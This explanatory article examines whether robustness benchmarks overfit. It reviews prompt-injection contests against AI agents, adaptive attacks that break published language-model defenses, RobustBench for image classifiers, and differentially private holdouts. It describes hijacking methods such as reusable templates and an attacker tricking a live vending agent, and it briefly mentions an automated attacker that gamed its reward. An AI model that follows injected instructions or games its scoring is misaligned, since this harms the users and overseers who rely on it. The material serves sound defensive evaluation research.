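Zou and colleagues found that most successful attacks in the 2025 challenge were highly tailored to a particular combination of model and goal. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks from the Arena that had beaten Qwen but didn't work on any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private), even though some of the closed models were quite vulnerable. These made up about a third of the benchmark's attacks on Qwen. About half of the benchmark's attacks on Qwen failed when rerun on Qwen itself, so some of the 95 probably succeeded by luck. Others must have exploited something specific to Qwen or to models like it, and those are still a real danger to anyone who uses Qwen.

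Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that a contest can exaggerate differences between targets. It was the least robust model in the Arena by a wide margin, but in the reruns it failed on 45% of attacks, compared with 53% for Qwen and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Perhaps contestants had found weaknesses specific to Gemini and used them repeatedly.

Another possible reason is that the benchmark kept at most nine successful attacks from each scenario, while in the contest every additional success raised Gemini's ASR. Much of Gemini's high contest ASR came from scenarios in which the agent operated a computer through its screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. The two explanations have different implications for Gemini's users, but the published averages don't distinguish between them.

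### New goals and new scenarios

The best evidence that attacks carry over to new goals comes from groups of nearly identical attacks. Zou and colleagues found a single-message template in which an attacker only had to replace the request. It worked on 58%, 50% and 45% of goals for three Gemini models, and on 33% for two models from other developers. An attacker with this template could expect it to work on a good share of new goals of the same kind, though probably somewhat less often than these figures suggest, because the researchers picked it out for having worked so widely.

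In the Arena, the largest such group contained 63 attacks that had succeeded on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The group shows that attackers can adapt one idea to many goals with only small changes. It doesn't show that one attack beats all nine models on half of the goals, because 63 successes can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of scenario and model.

Very few people found these broadly effective attacks. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of near-identical attacks, and in each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios, a single contestant wrote all the attacks. The 50 most active of the 464 contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. If a handful of people had not taken part, the results on transfer between goals could have been quite different. More contestants wouldn't necessarily make this evidence more reliable, unless more of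 them were highly skilled.

*Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition that the cloud company Lambda ran with the University of California, Berkeley, in which attacking AI agents faced defending agents on 21 held-out scenarios. The attackers produced 1,433 winning attacks, and a substantial number of these had the same basic form in different areas of work, as we would expect if some weaknesses are general. But attacks with the same form can differ greatly in how often they work, so we can't infer a transfer rate from the similarity among winning attacks.

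### Why the number of successes kept growing

For each model in the Arena, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This seems odd if contestants were learning from feedback, which should raise the success rate over time, or if they were running out of easy goals, which should lower it.

Contestants could succeed on the same goal repeatedly. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a winning attack with a few words changed counted as a new success. The total number of successes could therefore keep growing long after contestants had stopped finding new weaknesses, whereas the number of goals reached at least once can't exceed the number of goals in the contest.

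The overall trend also showed signs that contestants were learning. For several models, successes came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The researchers think contestants may have discovered effective methods during that period and reused them. The totals for two other models jumped when contestants discovered widely applicable templates.

This reuse makes high transfer rates harder to interpret. If a contestant beats one model and then adapts the same attack to another, the benchmark will contain similar attacks on both models, and each attack will probably work on the other model too. The 2025 challenge added OpenAI's o3 late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. Contestants presumably had well-practiced attacks by then.

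Contestants also attacked some models more than others, making about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus. Gray Swan limited this problem by hiding the models' names and randomizing the order in which each contestant saw them. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates. The number of attackers is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking of models by itself. The ranking could still depend partly on which models the most skilled contestants concentrated on.

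### Why neither contest isolates adaptive overfitting

Measuring an attacker's adaptivity gap requires comparing their success on goals they practiced on with their success on similar goals that gave them no feedback. In both contests, the researchers reran attacks on different models but kept the same goals. These reruns measure how well attacks transfer between models, which is also important, but they don't measure the adaptivity gap.

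The failures on rerun don't measure the adaptivity gap either. Every attack in the Arena benchmark had already succeeded once, so the starting success rate was 100%. If contestants had submitted all their attacks before seeing any results, rerunning only the successful ones would still have shown a drop. Feedback probably helped contestants find attacks, but we can't tell how much from the size of the drop.

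Measuring the adaptivity gap would be harder for attacks than for image classifiers. A classifier can label new images unchanged, but an attack written to trigger one action usually has to be edited to trigger another. Researchers would need to decide how much editing to allow. If they allow contestants to change only the request, they may count a useful method as overfitted because it needs slightly different wording. But if contestants can adapt freely using feedback from the new goals, those goals can no longer serve as a fresh test.

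Judging errors also complicate the results. The Arena's program for checking actions leaves little doubt about whether the agent took a particular action, but the language model that graded the replies was less exact, and contestants saw its verdicts in time to revise their attacks. Rerunning an attack with the same grader doesn't show whether people would also have found the reply innocent. Both contests are therefore better evidence about real weaknesses in the targets than about how much repeated feedback inflates an attacker's score.

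### Later rounds of the Arena

Gray Swan now runs the Arena as a recurring contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. New rounds matter because old attacks become less useful as models change. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyze the first round, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that tests must also change because real attackers keep adapting to particular targets and defenses.

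The benchmark from the 2025 challenge seems to have become outdated quickly. In late 2025, attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. This was probably the 2025 benchmark, which Anthropic lists in its system card, or safety report, for that model. By August 2026, Anthropic had replaced the benchmark because its models had almost stopped failing on it, according to the technology site TechFeed.

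The replacement uses attacks from the Arena's first round of 2026. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that an attacker using them succeeds against the model within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable because contestants attacked that model in the round that supplied the attacks. The warning is justified because a benchmark that includes attacks selected for beating one model will make that model look worse than an equally robust model that wasn't in the contest.

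A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 38% of the time, almost twice the reported figure, so successes must have been concentrated in particular scenarios.

Anthropic also ran a coding test and a browser test on its models. The coding test used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had practiced on the same scenarios against earlier models. The browser test used attacks from professional red-teamers. The table gives the results for models with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The last two columns show the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

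| Model | Arena attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding, within 200 attempts | Browser, within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 20% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 58% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 18% | 7% |

Sonnet 5 came last of these four models on the Arena attacks and first on both other tests. The coding test had only 40 scenarios, so small differences there mean little. But Mythos 5 was almost as robust as Opus 5 against the Arena attacks and failed in 71 of 129 browser scenarios, a gap too large to be noise. The tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts all differed between tests, so we can't tell which caused the reversal. A model's score on contest attacks is therefore a poor basis for choosing a browser agent. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model on the external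 benchmark, which is evidence of robustness to those attacks in particular.

Defenders can adapt to contests too. Gray Swan gives each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which the lab can use for training. Its next model may then resist those attacks without being much harder to beat with new ones. Automated attackers can also be adapted to particular models. The Beam report warns against comparing models by their results in one Shade test, because the attacker had trained against Claude models.

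### Stronger attackers and live targets

Contest results don't set an upper limit on what attackers can do. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker tested on an internal copy of the Arena. Against GPT-5.1, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI had trained it on different scenarios and goals, so it hadn't simply memorized attacks for these scenarios.

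The human figure looks low, because the Arena benchmark contains 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario. Contestants must therefore have beaten it on at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. OpenAI's copy of the contest, or its set of human attacks, may have differed from the original. Still, 84% is far higher than either figure. A model that withstood most human attacks in the contest was vulnerable to a better attacker on almost every goal.

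OpenAI also let its attacker practice on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker then tried its attack on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including lowering the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. This is one case, and the simulation was close to the real system, but it shows that an attack developed on a copy can work on the live system.

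Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest was a public challenge in which adaptive attackers could repeatedly target a simulated email assistant (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025). In total, 621 people in 224 teams made 370,724 submissions, or about 1,655 per team, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Teams earned extra points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few others had solved, which gave them a reason to work on hard targets. These totals show that the teams were persistent, but not whether their attacks work elsewhere. Microsoft's researchers have published the submissions, so others can test them on new targets.

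In a much smaller challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, about 2,000 people tried to get a live email assistant to reveal a secret (Willison, 2026). The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit instructions not to obey emails. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. At the 0.5% success rate that Arena contestants achieved against Opus 4.5, about 30 would have.

The newer model and the instructions may explain much of the difference. But attackers in the Arena could also see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. They made about 585 attempts each on average, compared with three each on the email assistant.

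## Do defenses that score well hold up against new attacks?

Defenses that score well often fail against new attacks. Most of the language-model defenses that researchers have retested stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, then failed once attackers could adapt to them. Defenses for image classifiers have held up better, at least against attacks that stay within the limits their developers planned for. New test items cause less trouble than new attacks, and the ranking of these classifiers stays mostly the same on new images.

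### Fitting the attacks instead of the test items

Suppose a filter recognizes the exact wording of 20 known jailbreaks and blocks nothing else. A benchmark that uses those 20 jailbreaks will give it a perfect score. Adding more goals, or new ones, won't change the score, because the filter checks only the jailbreak's wording. A jailbreak with different wording will still get past it.

Write $s_{S,A}(f)$ for the share of items in the test S on which the defense f withstands every attack in the benchmark's set A. What users care about is $s_{D,B}(f)$, the expected share of fresh items on which f would withstand a larger set B, which contains A and everything else a real attacker might try. The difference has two parts:

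$$s_{S,A}-s_{D,B}=\underbrace{(s_{S,A}-s_{D,A})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(s_{D,A}-s_{D,B})}_{\text{attack gap}}$$

A larger test reduces the adaptivity gap but not the attack gap. The attack gap can't be negative, since a defense that withstands every attack in B also withstands every attack in A. It doesn't depend on repeated queries. If a developer reads about the benchmark's attacks and trains a system to resist them, that system can have a large attack gap on its first submission. The worst-case bounds on queries for robust accuracy cover only the adaptivity gap.

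### How RobustBench tests a defense

RobustBench tests every image classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Three use the classifier's gradients, which measure how its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The fourth uses only the output. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an attack may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

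Some defenses make AutoAttack fail without making the classifier more robust. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero, because gradient-based attacks need nonzero gradients to work. They also exclude classifiers with random components and those that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image, because both are hard to attack in a standard way. They acknowledge that these rules could bias research and plan to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for such defenses.

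AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a classifier that follows the rules. The developers of one defense had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues became suspicious because the fourth attack, which uses the least information, had lowered the score by more than 10 points after the other three had finished. When they ran it from 30 random starting points instead of one, the score fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the fourth attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points. In 2021, this defense was the only one on the leaderboard with a warning.

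No known attack had reduced the robust accuracy of the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 to more than 0.06 points below the AutoAttack result. However, the lower figures came from the developers of those defenses, who had less reason than a rival to look for weaknesses.

Performance over time is a somewhat better test. Four defenses that ranked 11th to 14th on RobustBench in 2021 had fallen to 33rd to 36th by April 2026 because stronger defenses had overtaken them. Their best-known robust accuracies, between 59.53% and 60.04%, hadn't changed. In more than four years, nobody had submitted an attack that beat any of them on even one more of the 10,000 test images. Attackers may not have tried very hard, since breaking a defense ranked that low attracts little attention.

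Attacks can also overfit to defenses. Croce and colleagues suspected this had happened with the two most heavily tested classifiers. On one of them, the best attack beat the second best by 0.03 percentage points, or three images out of 10,000. When they repeated AutoAttack on a different classifier with four random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.016 points. A lead of three images on such a heavily tested classifier is very weak evidence that an attack will do better on others. RobustBench offers more than 80 downloadable classifiers so that researchers can test attacks on a wider range of defenses.

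### New images

Researchers can use CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues' rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, to change the images while keeping the attack the same. Ordinary accuracy fell on the new images, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1 and found a similar pattern for robust accuracy, with classifiers that scored higher on the original images also scoring higher on the new ones.

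That comparison covered only 39 classifiers with similar designs. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 classifiers on 23 kinds of changed images, including CIFAR-10.1, other image collections, and photographs with added noise, blur or fog. To save time, they used an attack that was about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gave nearly the same results on RobustBench's public models.

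For most kinds of changed images, robust accuracy on the original test explained more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy on the new one (R² above 0.9). This held for CIFAR-10.1 but not for some changes, including noise, fog and artistic pictures. Li and colleagues also checked how often pairs of classifiers gave the same answer on attacked images. Agreement on CIFAR-10 predicted agreement on CIFAR-10.1 with an R² of 0.99.

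One of their results looks at first like adaptive overfitting, because the best classifier's lead over the one in 111th place shrank from 27 points on the original test to 19 on the changed images. The best classifier's robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, averaged over the changed images, while the other's fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. Recht and colleagues looked for diminishing returns of this kind in ordinary accuracy and did not find them.

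But most of the changed images are much harder than the originals, and a harder test can shrink the gaps between classifiers' scores without any overfitting. The leader kept 63% of its original score, and the classifier in 111th place kept 58%. If tuning to the test images had inflated the best scores, the leader would probably have kept a smaller share than the lower-ranked one.

Li and colleagues' data also offer a more direct check. They fitted a straight line β that predicts a classifier's score on changed images from its score on the original test, and measured how far each classifier landed from the line:

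$$R'(f)=R_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(R_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

The researchers had trained about three quarters of the 706 classifiers themselves, so most had never appeared on the leaderboard. If leaderboard scores were inflated, the leaderboard's classifiers would fall below the line. Instead, the classifiers in second, third and fourth place on RobustBench in 2021 were 0.35 to 0.71 points above it. This check would miss inflation that affected all the classifiers equally, but it shows no sign that the leaders ranked highly because of the particular images in the test.

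### New kinds of attack on image classifiers

Li and colleagues then kept the original images but switched to six attacks that most of the classifiers had not been trained to resist. Two still limited how far pixel values could move, but used a higher limit or measured the total change differently. The remaining four altered the images in other ways.

The standard CIFAR-10 classifiers lost an average of 18 points both on changed images and under the new attacks, but the two experiments affected the ranking very differently. The table shows robust accuracy for four classifiers.

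| Place on the standard test | Standard test | Changed images | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| 2nd | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| 70th | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| 111th | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

These four kept their original order on the changed images. Under the new attacks, the classifier in 70th place scored 10 points higher than the leader, although it had been 17 points behind on the standard test. Robustness to the standard attack still predicted robustness to the two similar attacks fairly well, with an R² above 0.7. For two of the other four attacks, the R² was close to zero, so the standard score was useless for predicting robustness to them.

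Not all of this should be called overfitting, because RobustBench specifies exactly which changes an attacker may make, and most of these classifiers' developers didn't promise robustness to any others. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. Still, the ranking would be little help to someone choosing a classifier for a setting where attackers ignore the 8-out-of-255 limit.

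Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argued early on, in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, that AutoAttack, the standard attack, is unrealistic because it changes images too conspicuously. They attacked a classifier with no special defense and added a simple detector for altered images. AutoAttack fooled the classifier on every CIFAR-10 image it attacked, but the detector missed only 0–7% of the altered images, depending on its version. It missed 41–55% of those altered by two older attacks that look for the smallest change that works. AutoAttack was easier to detect at higher resolution. One version of the detector missed 11% of altered ImageNet images at 32 by 32 pixels and 4% at 64 by 64.

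A weakness of the argument is that the detector is itself a defense tested only against fixed attacks. It was trained on examples of altered images, and AutoAttack wasn't designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool it and the classifier together, as other researchers had already done with earlier detectors. Lorenz and colleagues show that AutoAttack is a poor model of an attacker who needs to go unnoticed, but not that a classifier with such a detector would be safe.

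### Twelve language-model defenses

The clearest failures are among defenses for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, typically because they had tested against a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated attacker. In the retest, the ASR rose above 90% for most of the 12 defenses.

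They chose an attack method for each defense and let it improve by trial and error. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents handle tasks such as email and travel bookings, the automated attacker had up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. For each model, the table shows the share of scenarios in which this attacker succeeded and the share in which a standard attack included in the benchmark did.

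| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, standard attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
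| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's task. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The other four are filters that look for malicious text.

With GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack never succeeded, even without a defense, so a leaderboard based on it would have shown an eight-way tie at a perfect score. With Gemini, PIGuard and MELON scored perfectly against the same attack, but the adaptive attacker beat them in 71% and 89% of scenarios, respectively.

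Of the seven defenses, PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defense. If robustness is the only measure, a filter can score well by blocking legitimate work.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompt-based defenses add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but with GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But they report that results vary a lot between runs of the search, and they ran the attacker only once per scenario.

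Training on known attacks didn't work any better. MetaSecAlign, a defense of this type, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attacker reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, another, failed on 100% of the HarmBench goals. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacked pictures also failed. Generating new attacks against the current classifier throughout training did work for images. The best entries on RobustBench in 2021 used variants of this method, which may be why their scores have lasted.

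The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a flawed judge is unlikely to explain the results. The check was sensible because one of their automated attackers had learned during training to score highly without achieving anything meaningful.

They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants together succeeded in every scenario. The automated attacker tried 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the contestants, since up to several hundred people attempted each scenario. Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker.

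Withstanding these attackers wouldn't prove that a defense can withstand new ones. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat their attacks as the new target, because that would recreate the same problem with a newer list of attacks. Attackers are also still improving, as OpenAI's automated attacker showed on the company's copy of the Gray Swan contest.

### How much of the rise comes from extra tries?

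The table compares one use of a standard attack with up to 800 queries by an adaptive one, so some of the difference could come from the extra tries alone. An unchanging attack that succeeded 0.2% of the time would probably score 0% when tried once on each of 80 scenarios. With 800 tries per scenario, it would succeed in about 80% of them. The results for GPT-5 Mini alone therefore don't show that adapting mattered.

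A US government evaluation avoids this problem. In January 2025, the institute now called CAISI tested an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that had done well against known attacks on AgentDojo. Its staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using some of the benchmark's office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81% (CAISI, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*).

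Both figures are for single attempts, so extra tries at test time can't explain the difference. The attackers can't have fitted their attacks to the particular tasks in the final test either. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other settings, which cover banking, travel and workplace chat. But the testers held back only the user's legitimate tasks, not the attacker's goals, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the attacks would work for new goals.

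CAISI separately measured the effect of repeated attempts. For five of the attacker's goals, the average ASR rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always be enough, so some combinations of goal and task must have been much harder than others.

Here, developing new attacks raised the ASR by 70 points, while repeating attacks raised it by 23. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of goals, and the ASR had less room to rise from 57% with repeated attacks than from 11% with new ones. But the result fits Jain and colleagues' finding that attackers did far better when they could learn from their earlier attempts.

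### Did the new attackers have an unfair advantage?

A defender could reasonably object that Nasr and colleagues used stronger attackers than the defenses were claimed to stop. If a developer claims that a filter stops ordinary attackers who make a few attempts, an attacker who gets past it with hundreds of queries and inside knowledge doesn't disprove the claim. Some attackers in the study did have unusual access. The one that faced the filters could see their confidence scores for whether a text was malicious, and some could read the method sections of the papers describing the defenses.

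Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally test systems this way. They assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because designs leak and computing gets cheaper. A defense may legitimately rely on attacks needing too much computation, as encryption does, but the amount needed has to be far beyond an attacker's reach. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defense secure if a group of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

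Their results also suggest that the budgets and access mattered less than the objection implies. Successful searches against defended models took a median of 14 to 46 queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 for GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defense. In a test of MELON on a Llama model, the attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowing how the defense worked and in 95% with full knowledge. Contestants didn't know whether a defense was present, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which a real attacker usually can't.

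The objection is stronger for defenses that only aim to slow attackers down. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't studying how hard each defense is to break, but their contest data give some indication, because contestants attacked the same task with and without each defense. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of attempts succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 6 tries for an even chance of success without MELON and about 173 with it. A company that blocks accounts after a few suspicious messages would benefit a great deal from that difference, even though contestants eventually beat MELON.

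Other defenses showed no such benefit. With PromptGuard, the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter probably didn't make the model more vulnerable. Contestants may have reused attacks that had already worked on the undefended version, or more skilled contestants may have concentrated on the defended one. The comparisons also covered only one task per defense, so MELON's result may not hold for other tasks.

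The 12 defenses are not a representative sample of what developers have tried. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent plans all its actions before reading any untrusted text, because attacks on such systems would be bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Instructions hidden in an email can't add a step to a plan the agent has already fixed. This protection doesn't depend on recognizing attacks, so a new attack has no special advantage. But it rules out tasks in which the agent has to read something before deciding what to do next.

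## How does a differentially private holdout limit what queries reveal?

An organizer can limit adaptive overfitting by adding random noise to the scores. If the noise is enough to hide the effect of any single test item, entrants can still learn roughly how good their entries are, but not enough about individual items to fit them. Differential privacy states this condition precisely. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records are in a database, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that it can also keep conclusions valid when analysts reuse the same data.

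### What the definition requires

Take two tests, S and S′, that differ in only one item. A mechanism M is any procedure that uses the test to answer queries, possibly with some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of tests and every set O of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O]+\delta$$

Smaller values of ε and δ mean that a single item has less effect on the probabilities of published results. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one item can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.105. If a defense has a 20% chance of getting a published score above 70%, replacing one test item can raise that chance to at most 22.1%. The δ allows for rare exceptions to this limit and is normally tiny.

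The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to add noise to each score. Replacing one of n items changes an average score by at most 1/n, so adding noise with scale 1/(nε) from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero) makes one score ε-private. For a benchmark with 400 goals and ε = 0.1, the scale is 2.5 percentage points.

Entrants can't undo this protection by analyzing the answers, because anything they compute from private answers, including their next entry, is just as private. But each new answer weakens the protection. Together, k answers that are each ε-private are at worst kε-private, and a more careful analysis lowers this bound to roughly √k times ε when k is large and δ is above zero.

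### Why private answers are hard to overfit

Suppose a defender sees only private answers and then chooses a final entry f. Pick one test item, and imagine that the organizer had replaced it with a fresh one before the contest. Because of privacy, the defender would have chosen each possible entry with nearly the same probability. The removed item would then have had no influence on f, so f would treat it like any other fresh item. On average, f therefore can't do much better on an item because it was in the test. This holds for every item, so with scores between 0 and 1,

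$$\mathbb{E}[s_S(f)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[s_D(f)]+\delta$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, defenses that withstand half of all fresh attacks can average at most 55.3% on the test. In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) credit the observation behind this bound to the computer scientist Frank McSherry.

An average guarantee still leaves room for a badly wrong score in an unlucky contest. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, give a stronger result for δ = 0:

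$$\Pr\{|s_S(f)-s_D(f)|>\varepsilon\}\le 6e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 1,000 items and ε = 0.1, the chance of a gap above 10 points is less than 0.03%. This ε has to cover all the answers the defender has seen, not just the last one.

These results concern the exact test score, but entrants see only a noisy version of it. The transfer theorem covers these noisy answers. If a private mechanism's answers are close to the exact test scores, they are also close to the scores on fresh data. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives a version for an (α, αβ)-private mechanism whose answers are within α of the exact test scores, except with probability αβ. All the answers are then within a constant multiple of α of the scores on fresh data, except with probability of order β.

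Both conditions are needed. Exact scores match the test perfectly but aren't private at all, while a leaderboard that gives every entry 50% is perfectly private but doesn't show which entries are better.

Jung and colleagues give a version with explicit constants. Suppose the answers $a_j$ to queries about entries $f_j$ are within α of the test scores except with probability β, and the mechanism is (ε, δ)-private. Then, for any positive c and d,

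$$\Pr\Big\{\max_j|a_j-s_D(f_j)|>\alpha+(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+c+2d\Big\}\le\frac{\beta}{c}+\frac{\delta}{d}$$

The proof uses a thought experiment in which, after the organizer has given all the answers, the test is redrawn from all the tests that could have led to them, each weighted by its probability given those answers. The redrawn test is statistically indistinguishable from the real one, so the answers must also be close to its scores, and therefore to the average score over all the plausible tests. Privacy keeps that average near the score on fresh data, because the answers barely favor one possible test item over another. Adding these two distances bounds how far the answers can be from the scores on fresh data, which proves the theorem.

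### Thresholdout, step by step

Adding noise to every answer is wasteful if most entries haven't overfitted. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that avoids much of this waste. Entrants have unrestricted access to a training set, which on a robustness leaderboard could be a public set of practice goals. The holdout comes from the same source, but entrants can use it only through the algorithm.

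The organizer chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, then adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold. For each entry, the algorithm does the following:

1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise, it computes the entry's average score on the practice set and on the holdout.
3. It compares the difference between them with the noisy threshold, plus fresh noise of scale 4σ.
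4. If the difference is smaller, it returns the practice score and leaves the budget alone.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.

Entrants could have calculated the practice score in step 4 themselves, so receiving it tells them only that the holdout score is probably similar. Without noise in the threshold, an entrant could make tiny changes to an entry until the answer switched, and so work out its holdout score almost exactly.

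This example shows how a defender could use up a budget of two. The threshold is 4 points, and its noise is too small to change any comparison.

| Submission | Practice score | Holdout score | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 79.0 | 75.2 | none | 0 |

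After the third submission, the defender knows that most of the apparent improvement on the practice goals was overfitting. The fourth answer is 2.4 points too high, which is within the error the threshold permits. The sixth submission scores best on the holdout, but the defender can't find that out.

In the formal guarantee, τ is the largest acceptable error, β is the allowed chance of failure, and k is the number of queries. The holdout needs a number of items of order

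$$\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

The total number of queries, k, can be exponentially large in the holdout size, n, because k appears only inside logarithms. But the number of queries that overfit the practice set has to stay below roughly n².

Small practice sets cause false alarms because their scores differ from the holdout scores by chance. If HarmBench's 100 development behaviors and 410 test behaviors came from the same source, a defense that withstands half of all attacks would get two scores whose difference has a standard deviation of 5.6 points. That difference would exceed a 4-point threshold almost half the time, even without overfitting. With 10,000 items in each set, the standard deviation would be 0.7 points, and these false alarms would practically disappear.

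A shared budget is also easy to sabotage. An entrant could keep submitting systems that have memorized the practice goals, using up one unit of budget each time until none is left for the other entrants.

### The random-label experiment

To show the danger of an ordinary holdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes. They chose the yes-or-no labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

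The simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated most strongly with the labels in the training data, then checked each one on the holdout. It kept an attribute only if the correlation had the same sign in both sets and was strong enough in both. The final classifier combined the remaining attributes. With 500 selected attributes, its accuracy over 100 runs averaged more than 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but about half on fresh data.

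As in the boosting attack, the classifier added up hundreds of small coincidences that happened to fit the holdout.

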